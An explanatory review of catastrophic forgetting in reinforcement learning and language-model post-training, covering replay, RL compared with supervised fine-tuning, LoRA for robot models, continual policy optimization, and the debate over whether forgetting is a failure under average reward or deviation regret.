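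Training can stall without replay, as it did on letter arithmetic puzzles, where the model must work out which digit each letter in an addition sum stands for. Standard training largely stopped improving within 150 steps, and the share of training problems the model could learn from dropped to zero. On the test problems, pass@1 and pass@64 both ended at 31.8%, which means the model solved nearly every puzzle either every time or never. Training problems that the model always or never solves provide no signal. With replay, which kept some correct answers in the training data, the model reached 58.6%.

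Unrecovered loss does not reveal this failure. It was only 0.2 points with standard training, compared with 1.7 with replay. One reason is that it is calculated from pass@1, so a problem whose success rate falls from 2% to zero adds only 2 points to the sum before averaging, even if those rare successes were the model's only way to learn the problem.

Shen and colleagues compared replay with two alternatives. The first was a KL-divergence penalty for moving away from the starting model. On mathematics, the penalty slowed learning and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. On programming, where the starting models could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, a strong penalty preserved that ability but sharply limited improvement. Such a penalty can protect only what the model could do at the start, whereas replay also protects what the model has learned since.

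The second alternative compared each new reward with the average of the last 64 or 128 rewards on the same problem, rather than with other attempts in the current group, so the model could learn even when every attempt in a group earned the same reward. This raised pass@1 on programming, but the model forgot more than it did with replay. A record of past rewards can discourage new mistakes but, unlike replay, doesn't contain the old solutions.

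Replay also allowed faster training. On mathematics, standard training collapsed at three and six times the usual learning rate, while training with replay remained stable.

Some of replay's advantage may come from the extra training data, since every step added at least 256 stored answers to the new ones. The researchers expect that larger models might have less interference, but they tested none above 8 billion parameters.

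### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

The fall in pass@64 is part of a wider debate about what reinforcement learning teaches models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their starting versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The paper concluded that this training makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't teach them new ways to reason.

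A high pass@k in mathematics can also come from lucky guesses, because the checker tests only the final answer. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models could solve in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The starting model had at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25, so guessing does not seem to explain the result on GSM8K.

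Later studies found exceptions to the narrowing. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) confirms that training most often raises pass@1 and lowers pass@1024, but on BoxNet, a task the starting model rarely solved, training raised pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off while pass@1 kept climbing. Both measures also improved on the logic puzzles and letter arithmetic in the table above, where, as on BoxNet, the model started with a very low pass@1.

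A fall in pass@k is good evidence that a model has lost the ability to solve some problems, but it may also have learned to solve new ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that, after training, the model could solve some within 256 attempts for the first time but could no longer solve a larger number. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all of eight attempts raised pass@256 above its starting level on difficult benchmarks.

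### Temporal forgetting

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, measured a similar loss by following individual questions through training. They saved eight checkpoints of each model and calculated the share of questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final one got wrong, which they call the temporal forgetting score. A 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning answered 39.7% of a set of olympiad problems correctly at the end, but at least one checkpoint answered 58.7% correctly when each problem was counted separately, so its score was 19.0%. If each question scores either zero or one and the starting model counts as a checkpoint, this score equals unrecovered loss.

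The scores ranged from 6.4% to 56.1% across three benchmarks and both supervised and reinforcement learning. By the paper's definition, these are shares of all the questions, although its abstract describes them as shares of the final errors.

The highest temporal forgetting scores are weak evidence of forgetting. They come from GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four choices per question. The model that scored 56.1% finished with an accuracy of 25.3%, about what guessing would achieve. A model that had learned nothing and guessed at random at each of eight checkpoints would get 90% of the questions right at least once and 25% right at the last checkpoint, for a temporal forgetting score of 65%.

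The olympiad problems are harder to guess, but their results have another source of noise. Each checkpoint gave only one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next word. On a borderline problem, a tiny change in the weights can turn a right answer into a wrong one, even if the model's chance of solving it has hardly changed.

A further experiment provides stronger evidence that the checkpoints differed. The researchers drew eight answers from each of the eight checkpoints instead of 64 from the final one. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose by more than 19 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and by more than 4 on the 2025 one. If every checkpoint had the same chance of solving each problem, spreading the answers across checkpoints would make no difference on average. Some earlier checkpoints must therefore have been better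 than the final one at certain problems. This method requires storing and running several versions of the model, and it does not stop the final version from forgetting.

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* that a model can keep forgetting even when its accuracy is flat. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems with images. Its accuracy levelled off after about 100 training steps, but the number of test problems it had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. By the end, it was failing about 190 of the roughly 500 problems it had solved at some point.

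The remedy, ReMind, occasionally has the model retry mastered problems during training. These reviews made up only about 2% of the training problems, but they cut the number of lost problems from about 190 to 155 and raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 60.25 to 64.06.

About 21% of the reviews included at least one wrong answer, although the model had previously got every attempt right. That figure alone doesn't prove forgetting, because a model with a constant 97% chance of success would make at least one mistake in eight attempts 22% of the time. Qin and colleagues found stronger evidence in a controlled comparison. Starting from the same checkpoint, the model reviewed the same problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below the level with immediate review.

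ReMind has the model generate new answers, while Shen and colleagues' method trains it on old ones. New attempts can repair a skill only while the model still succeeds some of the time, but a stored correct answer can help even once the model always fails.

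## Do large pretrained models forget less under reinforcement learning?

Shen and colleagues studied language models that forgot while training on one fixed set of problems. Teaching a new task to a large pretrained model puts more at risk, because the model already has many other abilities. Two common ways to teach the task are supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce supplied answers, and reinforcement learning, which has the model produce its own answers and rewards the correct ones. Several groups have reported that reinforcement learning damages old abilities less than supervised fine-tuning does, but in 2026 others found that it can still do a lot of damage.

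### Equal skill at the new task

A method can appear to cause less forgetting because it teaches the model less. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with each method, using different settings, and compared how much old ability the models kept at the same level of new skill. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and tested its old abilities on six standard benchmarks. They also taught a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

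Old abilities stayed almost level as the new skill improved under reinforcement learning, but declined under supervised fine-tuning. In mathematics, even a small gain on the new task from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old abilities. On the science questions, supervised fine-tuning gave the same trade-off for models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not remove the problem.

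### Why learning from one's own answers keeps a model close to where it started

Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time, B 10% and C 50%, and that A and B are both correct. Any policy that never gives C solves the task. If the model discards its wrong answers and keeps the rest in proportion, it ends up giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. The distance from the starting policy π₀, measured by KL divergence, is

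KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a)·ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] = 0.8·ln 2 + 0.2·ln 2 = 0.69

A teacher who always writes B is also correct, but a model that copies this teacher ends up at a distance of ln 10, or 2.30.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the wrong answers gives the policy closest to the original model among those that are always right. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest such policy the model can represent. Neural networks don't meet those conditions exactly. In the example, an ordinary gradient step raises A's score four times as much as B's, so training would push the ratio of A to B above 4 to 1. But even a model that gave only A would be at a distance of 0.92 from the original, much closer than the teacher's policy.

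To test whether this distance explains forgetting, they used a small network that they could train hundreds of times. It first learned to recognise items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained further on the digits alone. For a picture of an even digit, any even label counted as correct, so there were many ways to be right. The researchers measured forgetting on the clothing and plotted it against

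KL on the new task = average of KL(π₀‖π) over new-task inputs

Results from both training methods fell on the same curve of forgetting against KL, which accounted for 96% of the variation. This KL compares the policies in the opposite direction from the one in the proof, but the proof's direction still accounted for 93%. The size of the change in the weights accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, KL on the new task accounted for 71%.

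The researchers then calculated the correct labels that would keep the small network closest to its starting policy, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. A network that learned from the reinforcement-trained network's answers did about as well as that network. So supervised training can also preserve old skills if its answers are close to what the model would already have said.

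Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also penalises wrong answers. On the science questions, a version trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full method. A supervised method that added wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the important difference is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers.

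None of this explains how a large change on one task damages another. In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose a possible mechanism, using a simple linear model in which each answer has several wordings, such as "4" and "four". In supervised training, the model copies a teacher that is always right but prefers certain wordings. This raises the scores of those wordings on old questions too, where a wrong answer in a preferred wording can then outscore every wording of the right answer. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct wordings equally, so a model that starts with no preference doesn't acquire one. Liang, Jin and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, supervised training causes errors on a perfectly learned old task and reinforcement learning causes none. The proof assumes exact average updates, and a real model would already prefer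 some wordings.

### Robots that learned in sequence and forgot little

Shenfeld and colleagues taught each model only one new task. Hu and colleagues trained robot models on several tasks in turn, without returning to old tasks or using any special protection against forgetting. Their main model has 7 billion parameters and turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm. They trained it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at a task, and rewarded it only for completing the task.

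They did not let training change the original weights freely. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each large table of weights W₀ stays frozen, and training learns a correction made from two much smaller tables:

W = W₀ + B·A

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the researchers' default rank of 32, B and A together contain about 262,000, or 1.6% as many. After training, the researchers can add the correction to the original weights, so the robot doesn't need a separate network for each task.

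The table shows average success rates from three runs on three sets of simulated tasks from *LIBERO*. Forgetting is in percentage points, and a negative figure means improvement. The unseen tasks never appeared in this training.

| Task set | Before training | After training in sequence | Forgetting | After training on all tasks together | Unseen tasks, before and after the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
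| Spatial | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 85.8 | 51.5, 57.1 |
| Object | 55.6 | 93.2 | 1.0 | 95.7 | 19.6, 25.4 |
| Long-horizon | 83.0 | 89.8 | −2.4 | 90.5 | 83.4, 86.6 |

The robot kept nearly everything it learned and got better at tasks it had never practised. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, had little forgetting to prevent, and adding it lowered final success on the spatial tasks to 66.1%.

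Forgetting also stayed below two percentage points when the researchers changed the camera position, lighting, robot position or task order, and when they used two other robot models in different simulators. In a longer sequence of 30 tasks, the robot retained most of what it had learned.

The researchers then changed one ingredient at a time on the spatial tasks:

| Set-up | Final success | Forgetting | Success on unseen tasks |
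|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| All weights trained, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Small network with 12 million parameters | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

Reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting. The small network's forgetting score of 11.4 also greatly understates its losses, because the score counts only the skill lost after training on each task. Before reinforcement learning began, the network succeeded about 67% of the time on the same tasks. The figures in the table imply that its success rate just after training on each task averaged at most 25%, so it had lost most of its skill at later tasks before it trained on them.

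It is less clear why LoRA helped. Raising its rank from 32 to 512 allowed much more complex corrections, yet forgetting was only 0.6 points. Hu and colleagues point out that training all the weights changed some layers far more than others. But by their measure, the overall change was also about ten times larger than with rank-512 LoRA, so either the size of the change or its uneven spread could explain the greater forgetting.

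### A harder test for reinforcement learning

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that many earlier tests were too easy. One study used datasets released two to seven years before the model, whose pretraining data may have included similar material. Another drew its conclusions from a single jigsaw task.

The researchers built a benchmark from five datasets released between May and October 2025. A model that can read images learns to answer medical questions, then to find a path through a grid, solve geometry problems, complete jigsaws and finally interpret financial charts. They chose tasks on which the starting model scored poorly and gave the correct answers a relatively low probability. They trained all the weights of models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

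These results are for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column is backward transfer, calculated from the published score matrix. GSPO is a later variant of GRPO, and CPO is the researchers' own remedy.

| Method | Average just after training | Final average | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8 | 40.3 | −28.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | −17.7 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | −13.6 |
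| GRPO with a KL penalty on the new task | 58.7 | 52.2 | −8.2 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | −3.0 |

Reinforcement learning clearly caused forgetting, but supervised fine-tuning caused more, as it also did with the other two model sizes. This comparison is less clean than the one at equal skill on the new task, because the supervised models learned to answer directly, while the reinforcement-trained ones reasoned step by step first. That difference may account for part of the gap.

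Much of the loss came from path-finding, where GSPO's score fell from 85.9% to 43.2%. On the other three earlier tasks, it lost an average of 9.3 points. A path-finding answer counts as correct only if every move is right, so if a model's accuracy on each move fell from 98% to 92%, its success on ten-move paths would drop from 82% to 43%. The skill may therefore have declined less than the score did, although a robot that takes one wrong turn would still not reach its destination.

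The models also lost abilities outside the sequence. The 4-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 other benchmarks fell from 59.5 to 50.9 after GSPO. Its score on one mathematics benchmark rose by 6 points, while its score for describing charts fell by 23.

Reinforcement learning in a single new domain can be enough to cause forgetting. *CFA* reports that such training cut a model's score for counting objects in pictures by as much as 67%. The study also tested four text-only models, which forgot little even without the paper's remedy.

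### Which data should the divergence be measured on?

Shenfeld and colleagues measure how much the model's answers change on the new task. Luo and colleagues argue that the relevant change is on the old task, and prove a limit on how much performance there can fall:

loss on the old task ≤ B·√(H·D/2)

B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model produces. D is the average KL divergence per token between the old policy and the new one, measured on old-task questions and on partial answers that the old policy generated.

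In the proof, two policies that give nearly the same probability to every answer must have similar expected rewards. The gap in reward is at most B times the total variation distance between the policies. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between whole answers. That divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, which is H times D.

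With B = 1 and H = 100, an average divergence of 0.0002 allows a loss of up to √(50 × 0.0002) = 0.1, or ten percentage points of success. At 0.02, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out because success can't fall by more than that anyway. Answers in the experiments could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and at that length the bound stops ruling anything out at a divergence of only about 0.001. The bound is also only an upper limit. A model that switched from "4" to "four" in every answer could have a very large divergence and still get everything right.

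*TMS* (2026) derives a similar limit, and *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) bounds the damage from each small update by the divergence on old prompts. Divergence on the new task alone cannot provide a comparable guarantee, because a model with separate weights for each task could completely change its answers on the new task without affecting the old one. When tasks share weights, answers to both may often change together, as they did in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

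Divergence on the new task and forgetting don't always rise together. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested this relationship on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Larger divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset, but the relationship was often reversed on another. Each correlation used only six results, so this is weak evidence against a general rule, but it gives reason to doubt that the 96% fit from a small network will carry over to larger models.

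Both positions can be right, since new-task divergence could be a useful predictor of forgetting in many cases even though only old-task divergence gives a guarantee. The most direct comparison would test both measures as predictors on the same trained models, which neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues did.

Measuring how far a model diverges from its starting policy is also different from penalising that divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues used no KL penalty, but their models stayed close to the starting policy. Luo and colleagues added a KL penalty on new-task data to GRPO and concluded that it limited learning without reliably improving retention, but their scores are more mixed. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced forgetting from 13.6 to 8.2 points and raised the final average by 3.7 points, while barely reducing learning. For the 2-billion-parameter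 model, it reduced forgetting by a similar amount, but the model learned much less. Its path-finding score reached only 26% with the penalty and then fell to 4%, whereas it had reached 55% without the penalty.

A theoretical study, *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), finds that reinforcement learning protects old behaviour well if its target explicitly includes that behaviour and old and new answers hardly overlap. A reward for the new task alone does not include the old behaviour in the target.

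### Protecting the weights that moved most

Luo and colleagues looked for a way to limit old-task divergence without storing old data. For small weight changes, that divergence depends on the Fisher information, which elastic weight consolidation also uses to estimate each weight's importance. Calculating it for a large model takes extra computation. They argue that weights with high Fisher information tend to move further during training, so the distance a weight moved can roughly substitute for it.

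Their method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), compares the weights before and after each task. In each table of weights, it marks the 2.5% that moved furthest, or 10% for the smallest model, and adds them to a protected set S. During later tasks, the training loss becomes

L = L_RL + (λ/|S|)·Σ_{k∈S} |θ_k − θ̃_k|

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, θ̃_k is the weight's value at the end of the previous task, |S| is the number of protected weights, and λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, is 100.

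CPO uses the same underlying algorithm as GSPO. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it learned new tasks about as well as GSPO but finished 11.4 points higher. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final average of 56.2, close to GSPO's 55.9, so CPO's advantage depended on choosing the weights by movement.

The form of the penalty also mattered. When it used squared changes, as elastic weight consolidation does, the final average was only 57.4. Squaring greatly reduces the penalty for small changes. Moving a thousand weights by 0.001 each adds 1 to a sum of absolute changes but only 0.001 to a sum of squares. The researchers found that many protected weights drifted slightly under the squared penalty.

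CPO finished 11.9 points above GSPO on the largest model but only 3.9 points above it on the smallest, where path-finding ended at 24%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, CPO raised the average over the 11 outside benchmarks from 59.5 to 64.3, even though the score for questions about real-world photographs fell from 68.2 to 49.4.

*CFA* compared CPO with penalising the model for changing its predictions on sequences of random tokens. Across nine combinations of model size and new domain, this penalty kept the largest drop on any benchmark between 0.1% and 9.1%. Each of the other methods, including CPO, had a drop of at least 36% on some benchmark. Random tokens contain no examples of old tasks, so it may be possible to limit forgetting without collecting any. However, *CFA* warns that using random tokens cannot prevent interference with abilities close to the new task.

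### Can the findings be reconciled?

The two groups disagree partly because they asked different questions. Shenfeld and colleagues asked whether a model forgets less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning. They found that it does, and Luo and colleagues' results support this. Both groups' results are compatible with a model that forgets less under reinforcement learning but still forgets too much to be reliable.

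The robot results are harder to reconcile with the image-reading results, because the robot forgot almost nothing and the image-reading model forgot a lot. LoRA may well explain the difference. Hu and colleagues used it, and their robot forgot badly without it, while Luo and colleagues trained all the weights. But the robot tasks were also more alike, and the robot could already do more than half of them before training. The image-reading model started out solving only 21% of the path-finding problems and 25% of the jigsaws. Neither group ran the five-task benchmark with LoRA, so we can't yet separate its effect from the effects of the tasks.

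Forgetting may depend heavily on how much of the new task a model can already do. Shenfeld and colleagues started with a small network that had already been trained on pictures of both clothing and digits. *CFA* used the same two kinds of pictures, but its network had learned only clothing before it started on the digits, and reinforcement learning then cut its accuracy on clothing from 88.7% to 16.7%. For a network that has never seen the new task, even the closest good solution may be far from its starting policy. The two experiments were not a controlled comparison, however, and other differences in training could have contributed.

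Luo and colleagues argue that older datasets hide forgetting because models have already seen similar material. This is plausible but untested, because their newer tasks are also harder for the model and very different from one another. To test it, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their pretraining included such material.

The way researchers test old abilities can also affect the result. Shenfeld and colleagues plotted old abilities as a single score, which could stay level while one ability collapsed and another improved, as *CFA* found in image-reading models. This may not have happened in Shenfeld and colleagues' language models, since the text-only models in *CFA* forgot little. But the text-only and image-reading experiments in *CFA* also used different training tasks and benchmarks, so they don't show whether working with images makes a model more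 likely to forget.

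## Is losing an old skill always a failure?

Nearly every experiment so far has counted a drop in performance on an old task as a failure. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a monograph that Kumar, Marklund and colleagues first posted in 2023, argues that this is often wrong. An agent loses nothing by forgetting a skill that will never be useful again, and it may waste effort by trying to keep it.

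### The case for average reward

An agent that never stops running keeps accumulating experience, but it can do only so much computation at each step, so it can't review all of that experience every time it acts. It has to rely on a summary, such as the weights of a network plus a replay buffer. In a complex world, that summary will leave out information that would have been useful. An agent with unlimited computation and memory could retrain a fresh network on everything after each new observation, so it would never have to forget.

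Limited capacity matters even in a world that follows fixed rules. Kumar and colleagues imagine a program that predicts electricity prices, which follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large network can learn both patterns and then has nothing left to learn, but a network with room for only one does best by relearning each pattern when its season arrives, much as people relearn how to fill in their tax forms every year.

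The second premise is about the goal. A designer wants the agent to do well over its whole life, so the monograph proposes this objective:

maximise lim inf_{T→∞} E[(1/T)·Σ_t r_t], subject to a limit on computation per step

This is the long-run average reward. The "lim inf" matters only if the average doesn't converge, in which case it is the lowest value that the average keeps returning to.

Under this objective, an old skill has value only if it helps with something the agent will face later. A fraud detector can safely forget a type of fraud that new security measures have made impossible. Forgetting a skill that the agent will need again may also do little harm. A software engineer who has forgotten a programming language can relearn it at the start of a year-long project and still do the project well. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the usual tests, which score an agent on tasks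 it has already seen, may overemphasize memory.

They also point out that an agent benefits from learning how its world changes, because it can then judge what to remember. In one example, the agent earns a reward when the coin it chooses lands heads. The first coin does so 80% of the time. The second either always lands heads or never does, and before each toss someone may swap it for a new one, equally likely to be of either kind. Suppose the agent has just seen the second coin land heads. If swaps happen once in 1,000 tosses, the chance of heads next time is 99.95%, so the agent should remember the result and stay with that coin. If swaps happen 999 times in 1,000, the chance is 50.05%, and the memory is useless because the first coin is the better choice either way.

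The limit on computation is hard to dispute, but it justifies less forgetting than it might seem to. The parking agents, for instance, forgot because of interference, even though their network had room for all four skills.

### Forgetting error and plasticity error

For prediction problems, Kumar and colleagues make the trade-off exact. They compare an agent with an ideal predictor that remembers everything, and split the agent's extra error into two parts. One comes from forgetting and the other from "implasticity", a failure to take in something new:

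error = Σ_k [ I(Y; U_{t−k−1} | U_{t−k}, H_{t−k:t}) + I(Y; O_{t−k} | U_{t−k}, H_{t−k+1:t}) ]

Y is the answer the agent must predict after step t. U is the agent's memory at a given step, O is the observation at that step, and H is all observations over a stretch of steps. The sum runs over k, the number of steps back. I(A; B | C) is how much B reveals about A when C is already known. The first term is what the old memory would have added to the prediction, given the memory that replaced it and everything observed since. The second is what an observation would have added, given all later observations and the memory the agent formed after seeing it.

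Suppose an agent can store only one bit. It has stored that lever A works when moved left, and then it sees that lever B works when moved right. Each direction was equally likely beforehand. If the agent overwrites A's direction with B's and next has to use A, it can only guess, and its one bit of error comes entirely from forgetting. If it keeps A's direction and next has to use B, it also has one bit of error, this time entirely from implasticity. Overwriting A's direction does no harm if the agent never needs it again, but backward transfer would show a loss on A whether or not it does.

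Kumar and colleagues also analyse a learner that tracks a drifting quantity by moving its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each noisy reading. With unlimited precision, the forgetting error is zero because the old estimate can be worked out from the new one and the latest reading. With limited precision, a larger α led to more forgetting and less implasticity over most of α's range. The best α was smaller when the quantity drifted slowly, because old readings stayed informative longer.

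The split is hard to apply to a real agent because it depends on the probabilities of future events. It also assumes that the agent makes the best predictions its memory allows, so it leaves out the interference that gradient descent causes. It shows that an agent with too little memory must forget or stop taking in new information, but it doesn't show how much of a real network's forgetting was unavoidable.

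### Experiments with a returning task

To illustrate the argument, Kumar and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits with scrambled pixels and labels, so the correct answer for a picture of a 3 might be 5. One scrambling returned as every second task, and 99 others appeared once each. Each task had 400 different images, which arrived in batches of 16. Over the 2,000 steps of a task, each image appeared about 80 times, enough for a classifier to reach 100% accuracy. The classifiers also trained on 16 stored images at every step. Their score was their average accuracy on incoming batches.

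The first experiment compared a replay buffer of a million images with one of 1,000. The agent with the small buffer soon forgot a task that had appeared only once, while the other agent remembered it. Yet their average accuracy was similar. The only old task that mattered was the one that kept returning, which supplied half of all the images. The small buffer held a random sample of everything so far, so by the end about 500 of its 1,000 images would have come from that task, and about five from each of the others.

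In the second experiment, one agent wiped its network and buffer after every task. This clearly lowered its average accuracy when each task lasted 2,000 steps, but only slightly when each lasted 20,000. The difference makes sense if relearning takes about the same time in both cases, because a loss equivalent to 200 steps of correct answers would be 10% of a short task but only 1% of a long one.

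The third experiment kept the longer tasks and shrank the network's hidden layers from 1,000 units to 100, 25 and 10. As the network got smaller, the agent that wiped its data and weights overtook the one that kept them. At 10 units, the agent that kept them got worse over time, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to a loss of plasticity. However, wiping an agent removes its old data and also resets its weights, so this experiment doesn't show that forgetting itself helped. Testing an agent with fresh weights and a full buffer would help separate the two effects.

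These experiments show that an agent can forget a lot and still perform well on average, but they don't show how often that will happen elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues scrambled the labels to make old tasks less useful for new ones. Real tasks may have more in common, as some of the robot-arm tasks did. If so, forgetting a task that never returns can still make the agent worse at new ones.

### Would a bigger agent avoid the problem?

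Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed think that no agent can be big enough to stop learning. In an interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they defend the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent can therefore only approximate the world and must keep updating its approximations. On this view, every agent is like the small electricity-price predictor.

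*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* argues that the limits researchers place on agents can be arbitrary. It proposes a setting in which an agent of any size is limited because it is part of the environment.

Sutton nevertheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps reinitialising a few little-used units in a network. This is compatible with the big world hypothesis if the cure prevents interference. The agent would still have to choose what to keep, but it would no longer lose skills by accident. However, Sutton and colleagues developed continual backprop to preserve plasticity, so showing that the same ideas also cure forgetting would require tests on old tasks.

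### Judging an agent by the situations it meets

Some researchers who agree that learning should never end still reject average reward as the measure. Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that estimating an expected sum of rewards requires an experimenter to reset the environment and try again, but an agent in the real world can't return to an earlier moment. If an agent can't get from some parts of its world to others, a high average reward may only show that it was lucky in where it ended up, even though using the average seems to avoid the need for resets.

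Suppose two agents are each locked in a room without knowing beforehand what is inside. Each room has two levers. In the first room, the levers give a reward of 1 on 90% and 60% of pulls, and in the second, on 30% and 10%. The agent in the first room always pulls the worse lever, so it averages 0.60. The agent in the second room soon finds the better lever and averages close to 0.30. The first agent's average is about twice as high, although only the second has learned to pull the better lever.

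An earlier version of the paper, Bowling and Elelimy (2025), gives a formula for the proposed replacement, deviation regret:

regret = (1/T)·Σ_t ( E[G_t | changed policy, h_t] − E[G_t | own policy, h_t] )

Here h_t is the agent's history up to time t, and G_t is its discounted reward over a fixed number of steps from then on. The changed policy alters the agent's behaviour in some systematic way, such as always pulling the left lever. An agent is "hindsight rational" with respect to a set of changes if its regret approaches zero for every change in the set.

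If we look one pull ahead, the first agent's regret for not always pulling the better lever is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30, however long it plays. The second agent's regret approaches zero. So hindsight rationality identifies the agent that learned, even though that agent earned less. Elelimy and colleagues report experiments in which current algorithms failed to keep learning and deviation regret could detect the failure.

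The first agent can't estimate its regret if it never tries the better lever. Suppose it pulls that lever on a random tenth of its turns. In 1,000 turns, it would pull the lever about 100 times and win about 90 times. Counting each of those wins ten times gives about 900 wins in 1,000 turns, a win rate of 0.90, which is the correct estimate for always pulling the better lever.

Forgetting a skill that the agent never needs again does no harm under either average reward or hindsight rationality. Hindsight rationality can be the stricter standard when the agent does need the skill again. An agent that relearns task A every time the task returns keeps doing worse than a fixed policy that can do all the tasks, so its regret never disappears. But if the agent's network is too small for any such policy, the comparison may include only policies that are bad at some tasks. The agent could then forget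 and relearn without any lasting regret.

Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that deviation regret can't rank agents, because agents end up in different situations. In the example, the regrets of 0.30 and zero come from different rooms. The measure also gives very little weight to a single irreversible mistake. Suppose a sign had marked the better door and the second agent ignored it. That bad decision is one term in an average over T decisions, so its effect vanishes as T grows. All the later terms are calculated from within the poorer room. By this standard, a robot that drives into a ditch on its first day can still be hindsight rational if it then acts as well as possible from inside the ditch.

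### When forgetting pays

Average reward can measure how much forgetting reduces performance. Suppose task A returns every 1,000 episodes, and an agent that has forgotten it loses 20 successes while relearning. Forgetting then lowers the average by 20/1,000 = 0.02 successes per episode.

Rehearsing A would avoid this cost, but it takes training time away from other tasks. If rehearsal lowers success on those tasks from 0.90 to 0.87, it costs about 0.03 per episode, and the agent is better off forgetting. If success falls only to 0.89, rehearsal costs about 0.01, and the agent should remember. In general, forgetting pays when

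c/N < d

where c is the number of successes lost on each return, N is the number of episodes between returns, and d is the cost of retention per episode. With c = 20 and d = 0.01, the break-even point is one return every 2,000 episodes.

This calculation assumes that each visit to A is long enough for the agent to relearn it. If a visit lasts only five episodes, the agent can lose at most five successes, or 0.005 per episode. The calculated loss from forgetting is then even smaller, although the agent may fail at A every time.

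Now suppose A is handling an emergency, such as flying a drone after one of its motors fails. Forgetting still lowers average performance by 0.02, but all 20 extra failures happen in emergencies. Another agent could have the same average because it fails in an extra 2% of routine deliveries, scattered over the whole period.

A defender of average reward would reply that the rewards are set wrongly. If a failure in an emergency is as bad as 100 ordinary ones, forgetting lowers average reward by 20 × 100/1,000 = 2 per episode. Rehearsal could not lower it by that much, since the agent can lose at most one ordinary success per episode. This is a good reply when the designer knows how bad each kind of failure is. But it assumes that reward can express every goal, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists among the field's dogmas. Even a designer who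 accepts that assumption may have to choose a penalty for an accident that has never happened.

### Rare events and finite trials

The objective covers an endless future, so a finite trial can only approximate it. Kumar and colleagues did so by averaging accuracy over three finite sequences. If each episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting an emergency, a trial of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of containing none. It takes about 3,000 episodes to reduce that chance to 5%. Until an emergency happens, an agent that has forgotten how to handle one may even earn more reward than an agent that remembers, because it devotes no resources to rehearsal.

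An average over infinite time would include the emergencies, but no finite stretch of behavior can affect it, a weakness that Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. They compare an agent that behaves well from the start with one that ignores its observations for 10,000 steps and then behaves just as well. The two agents have the same long-run average.

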